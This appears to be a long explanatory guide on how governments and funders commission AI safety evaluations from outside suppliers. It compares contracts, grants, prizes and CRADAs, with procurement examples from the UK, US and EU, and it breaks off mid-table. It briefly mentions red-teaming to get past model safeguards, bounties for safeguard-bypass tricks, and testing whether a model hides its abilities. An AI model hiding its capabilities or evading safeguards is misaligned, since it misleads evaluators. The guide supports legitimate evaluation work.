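# Commissioning AI safety evaluations and tools from outside suppliers

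## Deciding what to buy and what to do in-house

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold up against misuse. Developers, the companies that train the models, run these tests on their own products. Governments and research funders also want results that do not come from the company selling the model. They can hire people to build and run the tests, or they can act as commissioners and pay an outside supplier, which may be a company, a university group or a charity. They can easily combine the two, so commissioners first decide which parts of the work to send out.

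### What a commissioner can buy

The simplest thing to buy is a question set, which is a list of questions in one field, such as virology, with a marking guide for each answer. A fixed set given to every model in the same form is called a benchmark. Computers can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended questions give a fuller picture of what a model knows. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes an approach in which specialists write the marking guides, a second AI model applies them, and scores from human experts calibrate that automatic grader.

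In an agent task, the model uses tools to carry out a job with many steps, whereas in a question set it would only describe the steps. It needs an agent scaffold, the software that gives it the tools, prompts it at each stage and helps it recover from errors. A supplier can deliver the tasks, the scaffold or both. A poor scaffold makes a capable model look weak, so two suppliers using different scaffolds can get different scores from the same model on the same tasks.

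Tests of hacking ability are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Finding the text proves success, so scoring is automatic. Larger tests use a simulated network, which is a set of connected virtual machines built to be attacked, and the agent must work its way from one machine to the next.

Some purchases, such as uplift studies and red-teaming, consist mainly of people's time. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and with existing tools such as a search engine. Red-teamers are specialists who attack a model's safeguards, for instance by persuading it to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. All of this work needs testing software, which a commissioner can buy, build or get for free. The UK institute, known as AISI, wrote its own, called Inspect, and released it as open source.

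These products differ considerably in how long they take and how strong a conclusion their results can support. The AI Security Institute sorted its testing into three tiers, which it called a work in progress. The first tier is automated testing, which is all a commissioner gets if it buys only a question set. These tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and the institute warns against making strong claims from them alone. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work tailored to the model. A large jump in capability leads to full expert red-teaming and possibly an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

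### How behaviour becomes a score

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to post the tweets saved in a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, used tasks of this kind in a trial that government testing bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other countries ran together. The agent gets a make-believe posting tool, so nothing reaches the internet, and the assessors receive a record of every step. The agent passes if it posts the harmless tweets and leaves the password out, or if it stops to ask the user. It fails if it posts the password. It also fails if it refuses the whole job or cannot work the tool. After many such tasks,

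pass rate = tasks that human assessors marked "pass" ÷ all tasks.

With invented numbers, an agent that passes 18 of 25 tasks scores 72%.

The meaning of that 72% depends on the definition of failure. An agent that leaked nothing but refused to post anything loses marks here, so the number measures both caution and usefulness. A commissioner who only wants to know how often passwords leak needs a different definition, or at least a breakdown of the failures. The record of the agent's steps also matters because, as agent-testing researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), a check on whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

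Seah and colleagues had both people and two AI models mark the runs, then calculated how often the people and the models disagreed. The people could see the models' verdicts, which may have inflated the agreement. Without a figure like this, a buyer who accepts machine-marked scores cannot tell how much of the score is due to grader error.

### Who the commissioners are

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest public body whose budget is easy to establish. It was set up in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that month that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute says it employs over 100 technical staff, and it gets £66 million per financial year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils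 Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million, without saying over how many years. In July ministers also moved the institute towards the centre of government, and Computer Weekly reported that it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute after a directive from President Biden in November 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, though its main role stayed about the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By November 2026 it was called the Center for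 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

CAISI has far less money than AISI, its UK counterpart. The Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The congressional agreement for fiscal 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole but gives the center "up to" $10 million. NIST (2026) puts the current sum at $11 million and requests $28 million for fiscal 2027. By the AP's ratio, $28 million would still be only about a third of AISI's budget.

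The AI Office, a body of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Its position differs from that of the two institutes because a test it commissions may affect how it supervises the company whose model is being tested. A supplier's mistake could then become part of a legal dispute.

Philanthropic funders pay for similar work, usually through grants, but they have no regulatory powers or access to government secrets. They sometimes fund work jointly with governments. For example, the UK government invited philanthropists, other governments and industry to join the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. By February 2026, the fund had a total of £27 million and was supporting 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute.

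### Reasons to buy and reasons to keep the work

The best reason to use an outside supplier is probably to get scarce expertise. Writing a marking guide for questions about dangerous pathogens takes someone who works with pathogens, and few institutes could keep such a person busy all year. Cyber security also takes a range of specialists. AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of the field to another, so a low score in one area doesn't mean the model will score low in the others, and a proper assessment needs specialists in several. Testing in several languages requires native speakers, and Seah and colleagues relied on the participating countries to provide them when testing agents in English and eight other languages.

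Buying can also save time if the institute commissions early. An evaluator may have only a week or two with a model before release, so the tests have to exist before the model arrives. Suppliers can build them while the institute's staff test something else. But tendering takes time too, and tests ordered after a worrying release will probably arrive too late for that release.

Having more than one team evaluate a model also has scientific value, because different teams draw out different abilities from the same model and make different mistakes in marking. When two teams reach the same answer by separate methods, a commissioner can rely on it more than on either result alone, provided the teams did not start from the same tasks or the same scaffold.

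Some of the necessary knowledge, however, cannot leave government. Designing a realistic test of whether a model helps an attacker requires knowing how attackers work, and the AI Security Institute notes that modelling this in detail often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and paths to harm. NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations and has it coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. So even when the work stays in government, an agency may have to decide whether to do it itself or rely on another agency.

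The need for access to unreleased models also favours in-house work. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers grant this access voluntarily, and each additional organisation that handles an unreleased model could leak it. A commissioner can partly avoid this problem by buying the test and running it itself. The supplier writes tasks in a shared format such as Inspect, and the commissioner's staff run them on the unreleased model without giving the supplier access to it.

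Institutional memory is easy to overlook when comparing prices. A score means little until it is compared with earlier models' scores obtained in the same way. AISI built up these baselines by periodically testing publicly available systems. If a supplier keeps the scaffold and settings, and employs the people who remember why a task was dropped, the commissioner may have to pay that supplier again or start over.

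The argument that in-house testing is more independent needs the most care. Civil servants have no product to sell and no developers as customers, which is an advantage over many suppliers, but they answer to ministers. The Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office, at a time when the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. In-house testing protects results from commercial pressure but can expose them to political pressure, which a supplier with a contractual right to publish might be better placed to resist.

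### Can governments build enough capacity?

Some advocates of outside evaluation argue that the government lacks the capacity to do the work itself. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that the US government has no standing, independent capability to assess new models, that third-party evaluators should be the backbone of the system, and that all this could start at once with no new agencies. Scale builds evaluations for developers and governments, and has worked with CAISSI since 2025. Its claim about the US government is overstated, since CAISSI exists and tests models, but it is not far off, given CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year. However, the US government's current lack of capacity does not by itself show that outside firms must build and run the tests. That conclusion also requires that governments could not develop the capacity themselves, and the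 evidence is against it.

Britain shows that a government can build its own team to test advanced AI. DSIT (2026), the department that housed AISI, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that its staff come from intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies, the employers said to outbid governments. The institute costs £66 million a year, less than half of one percent of the average annual public research spending that DSIT oversees, which totals £58.5 billion over four years. The American shortfall seems to result from a spending ceiling and a run of departures, including that of a director who was hired and fired within days.

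The claim is partly right, because no institute can cover every field in depth as fast as developers release models. AISI does not try to. It advertises more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, and says that running an uplift study for every domain of concern is impractical. Many governments could not copy Britain, which is rich and has a head start, but they can share the work as well as build or buy. Seah and colleagues, for example, took most of their tasks from seven public datasets, Kenya contributed ten new ones, and Singapore ran the tests for everyone. None of this supports outsourcing all the work. Scale itself wants government experts to define the risks and interpret the findings, and officials who have never run a test will struggle to tell a good one from a bad one.

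Suppliers gain most directly if ministers accept the strong version, since every post an institute leaves unfilled could become contract work. The wider industry seems less attached to it. techUK, the trade body for British technology firms, had lobbied for more money both for AISI and for a public scheme that buys research and development from companies, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) welcomed both increases. Developers could also gain, because they can restrict an outside firm's access or stop using the firm. The AP makes this point about the evaluators that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting. Yet OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, so it would be wrong to treat developers as simply opposed to public testing. AISI has an interest in the opposite conclusion, because its account of what only state evaluators can offer is also an argument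 for its own budget.

### Four questions before spending

The type of evaluation to buy depends on the decision it will inform. A cheap automated test is enough to decide whether to examine a model more closely. Advising a minister that a model is too dangerous to release requires expert red-teaming or human studies, and a threshold for action set in advance. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too immature for evaluations to certify a model as safe, so a buyer who wants such a certificate should probably not commission an evaluation.

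That determines what access the evaluation needs. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 without the cooperation of its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai had released the model for anyone to download. To find the upper limit of what a closed model can do, AISI wants a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to train the model further. If no developer has agreed to give this access, a supplier may deliver an excellent test that nobody can run properly.

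The next question is how long the result must stay valid. A one-time evaluation of this year's models can use public questions and be retired afterward. A series meant to track progress for several years needs tasks that today's models fail, with partial credit so that scores can rise before models fully succeed. It also needs a budget for replacing tasks that models have mastered.

Last, the commissioner should write down who must not see each part of the work. Developers can deliberately or accidentally train on questions that become public, and they may be able to log the questions when a test runs on their own servers. Some test material would also help criminals. Any part that the supplier must not see, such as classified information about attackers, stays in-house.

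## Choosing between a contract, a grant, a prize and a joint research agreement

How a commissioner pays for outside work affects who comes forward, what they deliver and who loses money if the work fails. With a contract, the commissioner buys something it has specified. With a grant, it supports work that a researcher has proposed. With a prize or bounty, it promises money to anyone who meets stated criteria, and those who fall short get nothing. US federal laboratories can also use a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), under which a laboratory and an outside partner do research together and the partner receives no federal money.

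### Contracts, grants and prizes

In a contract, the commissioner writes the specification, or at least approves it, and usually pays in stages or on delivery. If the work takes longer than planned, the supplier bears the extra cost under a fixed price, and the commissioner bears it if it pays by the day. The parties can agree on any split of ownership. A commissioner can buy the test questions outright, though probably at a higher price, because the supplier then can't sell them to anyone else. A new public tender is slow, but a supplier already on a purchasing framework can start much sooner through a call-off contract, an order under terms both sides have already accepted.

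Grant applicants write their own proposals within the funder's priorities. The funder bears most of the risk, because researchers who honestly report that an idea failed still get paid. Researchers usually keep what they produce and publish it, while the funder gets a licence to use it, but the grant agreement has to specify this. Funders don't always pay in advance. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a fund that pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, so a small charity needs savings to cover the first weeks. The fund's stages add up to eight to ten weeks from application to decision.

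A prize sponsor writes the criteria for success but leaves the method open. It pays at the end, so entrants bear the cost of failure, and the prize has to be large enough to make up for that. Suppose an agent task costs £4,800 to write and entrants expect the judges to accept one in four (both numbers are invented). Then

break-even prize = cost of an entry ÷ chance of winning = £4,800 ÷ 0.25 = £19,200.

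People will enter a prize contest for less money if they enjoy the problem, want the recognition or have already done most of the work. A modest bounty is therefore better for collecting things people already have, such as a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, than for getting months of new work done. KEI's *Annotated Bibliography of Articles and Books on Innovation Prizes*, a reading list from a group that campaigns for medical prizes, includes a 2010 thesis based on interviews with teams that dropped out of a car-design contest. The bibliography presents the thesis as an illustration of the limits of small prizes.

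The rules of the competition decide who owns a winning entry. Spulber (2014), in *Prices versus Prizes*, examined the 2010 US law on government prizes, under which winners choose whether to transfer or license their intellectual property to the government. An agency that needs to use the winning tests should therefore get entrants to agree to a licence before the competition opens. A competition can open quickly, since the sponsor only has to write the criteria and find judges, but nobody can promise when, or whether, a winner will emerge.

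### What US law allows, and what a CRADA is

The law limits which instrument an American agency can choose. The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) requires an agency to use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire goods or services for the government's own direct benefit or use. The agency uses a grant when its main purpose is to support some public aim and it does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect to be substantially involved, it uses a "cooperative agreement" for the same purpose. So an agency should normally use a contract to buy a set of tests to run on next year's models, but it can give grants to help the field get better at designing such tests.

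Under a CRADA, section 3710a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to joint research, "but not funds to non-Federal parties". The partner may contribute all of these, plus money. The definition of a CRADA excludes procurement contracts and, despite the similar name, cooperative agreements, so a laboratory that wants to pay its partner needs a separate instrument.

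Under a CRADA, only the partner can contribute money, not the government. The laboratory may use that money to hire people for the project, and they don't count against the agency's limits on full-time staff. This could help CAISSI a good deal because its budget is small, but it raises a concern about conflicts of interest if the partner sells AI models or depends on a company that does.

In a joint research agreement, the two sides write the research plan together. The U.S. Code's ownership rules for these agreements deal mainly with inventions. The partner may keep title to anything that its own employees invent alone, and the government normally gets a free licence to use it. If a laboratory employee invents something under the agreement, wholly or in part, the partner must have the option of an exclusive licence within a field of use negotiated beforehand, and the government keeps its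 own right to use the invention. These rules suit a new chemical process better than a list of test questions, which is mostly text and data, so the agreement should state who may use, sell or publish the questions.

A joint research agreement can start quickly. The governing section of the law requires no competition, and an agency head who wants the power to reject or change a draft agreement from a government-run laboratory must use it within 30 days. The laboratory may not disclose its partner's trade secrets, and it can withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years. This secrecy could help keep test questions from developers, but it could also keep outsiders from seeing what they need to judge the work.

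### What the commissioner has to know

Economists have studied a broader version of this choice, in which patents are also an option. In *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, Wright (1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts and concluded that the choice depends on the gap between what inventors and funders know. An inventor who sees a demand that officials have missed can develop the product, patent it and recover the cost from customers, without having to persuade a funder. To use a research contract, a funder has to know what work is worth doing and roughly what it should cost. To offer a prize, it has to know what success is worth and how to recognise it, but not who is likely to succeed or by what method. According to KEI, Gallini and Scotchmer (2001) argued that prizes tied to an innovation's social value are the best system when the sponsor knows that value.

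Patents give suppliers little incentive to develop safety evaluations, because a test built in the public interest has few paying customers apart from governments and developers, and selling it widely would expose its questions to the companies whose models it is meant to test. That leaves contracts, grants and prizes. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) argues that no single mechanism is best for supporting research, and that comparisons only make sense within a specific creative environment.

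A commissioner that wants more evaluation tasks of a familiar type knows what it needs and how a supplier would make it, so a contract is the obvious choice. It may not know how anyone would break a particular safeguard, but it can recognise a break, so a bounty would suit. If it wants to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities during tests, it may not know what method to use or what a convincing result would look like. In that case it can't write a sensible specification or fair prize criteria, and it will probably do better to fund good researchers and accept that some will fail.

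Historical evidence gives some reason to be wary of prizes. *Inventing Prizes*, a survey of evidence from Britain, France and the United States, found that administered reward systems had several disadvantages in design and practice, and suggested that these might come from operating outside the market. I would not fully apply these findings to evaluations, because there is no ordinary market for them that would do the job better. The findings do suggest that a commissioner should consider how its judges will decide before considering the size of the prize.

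### Paying for what is easy to count

Whatever instrument it chooses, a commissioner will want to tie payment to results, but the results that are easiest to count are usually not the most important. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyse this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers would put more effort into the basic skills tested, but critics feared they would put less into teaching curiosity and creative thinking.

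In the model, the person doing the work divides effort between two activities. The buyer can measure one of them, such as finishing a building job on time, but not the other, such as attention to detail. Payment takes the form

pay = α × measured output + β,

where β is a fixed sum and α is the rate for each unit of measured output. An hour costs the worker the same whichever activity it goes to. An hour on the measured activity brings in extra money whenever α is above zero, while an hour on the unmeasured one never does, so all the effort goes to the measured activity. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the buyer ends up paying for nothing. With α at zero the worker has no reason to favour either activity and is willing to follow the buyer's instructions, up to the amount of work he or she would do without a bonus. The best arrangement in this case is therefore a fixed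 wage, and that holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

Suppose a supplier of agent tasks is paid £6,000 for each task that runs and produces a score, and its staff cost £600 a day. An easy task takes two days to write, so the supplier makes £4,800 on it. A realistic task, with believable files and several ways to succeed or fail, takes twelve days, so the supplier loses £1,200. These figures are invented, but a flat price per task does reward writing easy tasks over realistic ones. The commissioner will get many easy tasks, the best models will pass nearly all of them, and the test will no longer distinguish one model from another.

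A fixed price for the whole batch doesn't solve this, although it resembles the fixed wage in the model. A firm that has promised 50 tasks for £300,000 keeps whatever it saves by writing simpler ones. Paying for people's time is closer to that wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by the economists Laffont and Tirole in which concern for quality helps to explain why buyers agree to cover suppliers' costs. Under this arrangement, the commissioner bears the risk that the work takes longer than expected.

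A commissioner can also try to measure quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too. The commissioner could require that a human expert solve each task, record how long it took, and check that current models fail a certain share of the tasks. It needs the expert because every model will also fail a task that has a mistake in its marking guide.

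Two further results in the paper are less well known and seem useful here. First, a buyer should give the easily measured work to one worker and the rest to another. A commissioner could pay one firm for each virtual machine it sets up, and pay another for its time designing what happens on them. Second, limits on a worker's outside work matter most when the buyer has no good measure of the work it is paying for. A supplier on a day rate that also has a client paying by results will be tempted to give that client its best people, so the commissioner may want the contract to name the staff who will do the work.

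The argument weakens if effort on quantity also improves quality. For example, a supplier might build good shared software that makes every task quicker to write and easier to write well. The argument also leaves out reputation, which gives a firm that expects to stay in business for years a reason to do good work even when nobody is currently measuring it.

### What suppliers hope to get

Nobody outside a supplier can see its motives directly, but the terms of payment give some idea of what to expect.

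A firm that depends on contracts wants to win the next one, which encourages it to deliver on time and be responsive but discourages it from telling the buyer that its favourite test measures very little. The same pressure may also favour alarming findings, since these can make it easier to win more work than dull ones. A commissioner can reduce this pressure a little by paying for negative findings on the same terms as any others and by giving the follow-up work to a different firm.

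Academics with grants usually want publications, so they depend less on the funder's approval. Peer reviewers may also catch mistakes that officials would miss. But journals and conferences reward novelty, so a university group may lose interest once a benchmark needs two years of upkeep. Researchers also want others to be able to check their work, which gives them a reason to publish test questions that the commissioner wants to keep secret.

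A startup's investors expect it to grow, so it will probably prefer to own the tool and sell it to other customers, most obviously AI developers. It may accept a low price for a first government contract because having the government as a customer helps it raise money, then charge much more once the commissioner depends on its software. Prizes appeal to startups for a similar reason, since the publicity from winning can be worth more than the prize money.

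The motives of unpaid partners are the hardest to judge. A company that puts its own staff into a CRADA presumably gets something in return, perhaps familiarity with officials or the chance to have its methods become standard. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI's head of policy said he hoped the company's joint chemistry benchmark would be a blueprint, and that the company could repeat the exercise in any field the government cared about. That is not improper, and the government chose the subject. But a commissioner that pays nothing cannot withhold payment if it is unhappy with the work, so it may have the least control over free help.

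### An illustration: 50 agent tasks in six months

In an invented example, a commissioner needs 50 new tasks in which an AI agent has to do several hours of computer-security work. It needs them within 26 weeks, before developers release their next models. A good task takes eight days to write at £600 a day, so each task costs £4,800, and all 50 take 400 days and cost £240,000. A team of five would need 80 working days, or 16 weeks.

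On the AI Security Institute's timetable, a grant decision takes eight to ten weeks, and the kick-off meeting can come up to two weeks after the parties sign. The team might begin in week 12 and finish in week 28, which is too late. The institute's fund also caps each grant at £200,000. Even if the commissioner found a faster scheme with more money, it would have trouble holding researchers to exactly 50 tasks if they became more interested in a different question partway through.

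A bounty could open within a few weeks and might attract security specialists who would never answer a government tender. But if the judges accept one entry in four, the commissioner needs 200 entries to get 50 tasks. At a day each, checking them takes 200 staff days, half the time needed to write the tasks in-house. A prize that covered entrants' risk would be £19,200 per accepted task, as calculated above, or £960,000 in all. A smaller prize would save money but make it less certain that 50 usable tasks will arrive. Entrants can also do what they like with the 150 rejected tasks, including posting online any that closely resemble accepted ones.

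A commissioner can use a CRADA only if it is a US federal laboratory, and it then needs a partner willing to pay the £240,000 cost. This might work if a company had already written most of the tasks and wanted the laboratory's knowledge of real attackers to improve them. Otherwise the partner will fit the work around its paying customers, and in week 20 the commissioner can do little about it beyond asking the partner to give the work priority.

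A contract fits best because the commissioner can describe what it wants and check what it receives, and it has a firm deadline and the money to pay. If it can place a call-off order in six weeks, the team finishes in week 22, which leaves four weeks for checking. I'd have the supplier write the first five tasks at a day rate, which takes about two weeks, and use them to agree on what a good task looks like. The supplier can then write the other 45 at a fixed price and be paid when each batch passes an inspection based on those five.

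If nobody had yet worked out how to write such tasks, I would move the deadline and give grants. If the commissioner knew how to build tasks but had run out of ideas for them, it could combine a prize with a contract. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) models a buyer that needs both a new idea and someone to carry it out cheaply. In the model, the buyer should favour the person who had the idea when awarding the follow-up contract if the idea's value is above a certain threshold, and put that person at a disadvantage if it is below. The commissioner could offer a small prize for task designs and then let firms compete to build the best ones, favouring a designer in that competition only if the design is outstanding.

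### Comparing the instruments

| | Contract | Grant | Prize or bounty | CRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the specification | Commissioner | Applicant, within the funder's priorities | Commissioner sets the criteria; entrants choose the method | Laboratory and partner together |
| When money moves | In stages or on delivery | During the work, sometimes in arrears | After success | Never from the laboratory to the partner |
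| Who bears the risk of failure | Supplier under a fixed price; commissioner under day rates | Mostly the funder | Entrants, though the commissioner may lose time | Each side bears its own costs |
| Who owns the result | Whoever the contract names | Usually the researcher, with a licence for the funder | Depends on the rules; often the winner | Partner keeps its own inventions; the agreement should settle the rest |
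| How fast it can start | Weeks under a framework, longer with a new tender | Eight to ten weeks to a decision in the AI Security Institute's fund | Quick to open, with no certain finish | No tender; up to 30 days for agency review, plus negotiation |
| Best suited to | Known work with a deadline | Open questions | Results that are easy to recognise but hard to plan | Work that needs a federal laboratory's people or facilities |

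A commissioner can often tell during the work that it chose the wrong type of agreement. If a contractor keeps asking for sensible changes to the specification, the work was probably research and a grant would have suited it better. If a funder starts sending its grantee weekly instructions and delivery dates, a contract would probably have been better. In the United States, that level of involvement may also mean the agency should have used a cooperative agreement.

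The signs of trouble with a prize are a handful of entries from people who already had the material, or so many poor entries that judging them takes longer than doing the work would have. A joint research agreement (CRADA) is in trouble when the laboratory has an urgent deadline and the partner doesn't, or when each new version of the plan looks more like the partner's product. If all 50 tasks arrive early and run perfectly, but every leading model solves them on the first attempt, the commissioner should reconsider what it was paying for.

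## Writing and awarding a contract

After deciding on a contract, a commissioner has to find out who could do the work, describe it, decide whether to split it up and settle how to compare bids. It then needs a legal route to a supplier, and it has to publish the result. Britain, the EU and the United States have all bought AI safety work this way since 2024, and their public records show problems at almost every step.

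### Sounding out the market

A commissioner needs to know whether anyone can supply what it wants before it commits to a specification. It can publish an early notice, or send several suppliers a rough draft and ask what they would charge and which terms would deter them. It can then still change the plan if it learns that only one firm thinks the work is possible. Suppliers tend to describe a need that their own products meet, so the commissioner should talk to more than one. It should later give every bidder the information it gave those suppliers.

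The AI Office told potential suppliers about its 2025 tender for technical help with AI safety before opening it. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the office would soon be looking for contractors and that readers could sign up for details. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the tender as an example of public money that safety organisations were missing out on.

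The warning mattered because bidders had little time. According to licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of the tender, the call came out on 10 July and bids were due on 25 August. That left 46 days over the summer holidays to prepare a bid, and one of the winning bids involved six organisations. Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that bidders could submit questions through an online tool. Such a tool keeps a competition fair only if all bidders see the answers.

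### Describing the work

AISI does not have its own purchasing office, so its parent department, DSIT, has run competitions for it. In 2024, DSIT asked suppliers to design and build capture-the-flag tests, each measuring one ability that an AI model would need to carry out a cyber-attack (DSIT, 2025). A supplier can start work from that description, and an official can later check whether each test isolates one ability.

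The public description of AISI's much larger 2025 contract for cyber and autonomy evaluations is far less specific. The supplier is to help AISI deliver "high quality research and evaluations" that support decision-makers. Bidders presumably received fuller documents, but outsiders can't tell how many evaluations AISI is buying, or what kind.

Vague wording causes more trouble in the contract than in the public notice. Suppose a supplier agrees to deliver "a suite of high-quality agent evaluations". If it hands over 40 trivial tasks, it has arguably done what it promised. A better clause would require 40 agent tasks in a named software format, each of which a human expert has completed in two to eight hours, delivered in four batches with a working marking script. The commissioner could then reject a task that fails any part of the clause, and the supplier could work out what the job will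 cost.

A commissioner may be unable to specify the tests exactly because it doesn't yet know which dangers to test for. The AI Office dealt with this by specifying a process for designing them. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (the tender notice, not the law) has contractors start by holding workshops with the office. The workshops produce a risk model, a set of scenarios, and thresholds at which the risk becomes serious, and the tests are based on these. But bidders have to price tests that nobody has designed yet, and the office has to agree the details with a supplier that has already won. A commissioner could instead sign a short first contract for the risk model alone, then let firms compete again to build the tests.

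### Splitting the work into lots

A lot is a part of a tender that suppliers can bid for separately. The AI Office divided its tender into six. Five of them each cover one type of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of human control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which in Werner's account include social disruption and damage to democracy

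The sixth lot is for the software, cloud support and methods needed to run agent tests on any of these subjects.

Contractors on the five risk lots have broadly the same duties, to varying extents. They build new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, add existing public tests to the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the office regularly and, on request, carry out red-teaming or uplift studies.

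Dividing a contract into lots lets a commissioner hire specialists who could not bid for the whole job. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes the group that won the first of six lots. FAR.AI, a research charity, leads it with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. Three subcontractors add threat modelling, weapons expertise and evaluation engineering. SecureBio will adapt its existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how well human experts do on them (SecureBio, 2026). A general consultancy bidding for all six lots would have had to find specialists like these for every subject.

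Splitting the work also means that somebody has to make the parts work together. The tests from five groups must run on the sixth supplier's software, and if that supplier settles its format late, the others will have built their tests on guesses about it. The call Werner described was for all six lots at once. A commissioner splitting work this way would do better to choose the common software first, or name an existing format in every specification.

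Each lot also gets only part of the money. The Future of Life Institute put the whole tender at €9.08 million before it opened, and licitatia.ro listed an estimate of €9.33 million afterwards. The Commission may have revised the figure in between. Either way, the average lot is worth about €1.5 million, or some €500,000 a year over three years, which is not much to share among six organisations.

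### Call-offs and basic ordering agreements

Most of AISI's known purchases are call-off contracts from a "dynamic purchasing system", a list of approved suppliers that stays open to new firms. The department invites suppliers on the list to a small competition or, in some cases, picks one directly.

This makes British award notices easy to misread. The notice for the 2025 cyber and autonomy contract is headed "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition", but 18 suppliers competed for it. The department had invited bids through the list instead of advertising publicly. A contract for which DSIT considered only one supplier has the same heading. Readers have to check the number of tenders and the reason given to tell the two kinds of award apart.

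US agencies can use a looser arrangement, the basic ordering agreement, when they expect to buy something but don't yet know how much or at what price. The agency and the supplier agree on the terms of any future order, usually with a ceiling on the total. The agency then issues task orders as needs arise, and the supplier is paid only for those. This suits model testing, since an institute can have a biology specialist ready before it knows which model will raise concerns. But the supplier has no guaranteed income, so it may not keep its best people available for future orders.

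NIST signed at least two such agreements in 2025 on behalf of its AI centre, then called CAISI, for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists SecureBio's agreement as starting on 14 August 2025 with a $3 million ceiling. It shows one task order, dated 17 October, two months after the start, for $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling.

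Signature Science (2025), a scientific consulting firm in Texas, announced an agreement that October, also with a $3 million ceiling. The company says it can run laboratory uplift studies and red-team models, services it also offers to AI developers. The two ceilings total $6 million, more than half of the US centre's annual budget. NIST probably never expected to spend up to both ceilings, and a ceiling is a poor guide to what a supplier will earn.

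For cyber tests, NIST placed an order under an existing arrangement for cybersecurity and privacy support. HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), a commercial copy of federal data, lists a one-year order to Analygence, a small business in Maryland. The order was worth up to $2,095,338, of which NIST had committed $813,700. The database estimates an average of 13 full-time staff, or about $161,000 per person. NIST pays for hours worked, which avoids the incentive a flat price per task would give the firm to write easy tasks quickly.

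Only two firms bid for that order, which NIST had reserved for small businesses. Using an existing arrangement saved NIST from running a new tender, but it limited the competition to firms that had joined to do cybersecurity support. Specialists in testing AI agents might not have been among them. DSIT received nine times as many bids for similar work under its cyber and autonomy contract, probably in part because it used a list of AI suppliers.

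### What a 70/20/10 weighting rewards

AISI's cyber and autonomy contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, a small research organisation. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 13 of the 18 bidders were small or medium-sized firms. DSIT gave 70% of the marks for quality, 20% for price and 10% for social value, which means wider public benefits that a bidder promises, such as apprenticeships.

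The notice does not include the formula for turning prices into marks. Public buyers commonly give the cheapest bid full marks and reduce the others in proportion, so that

score = 0.7 × quality + 20 × (lowest price ÷ bidder's price) + 0.1 × social value,

with quality and social value each marked out of 100. Imagine two bids, one from a specialist group and one from a large consultancy.

| | Specialist | Consultancy |
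|---|---|---|
| Quality mark | 85 | 70 |
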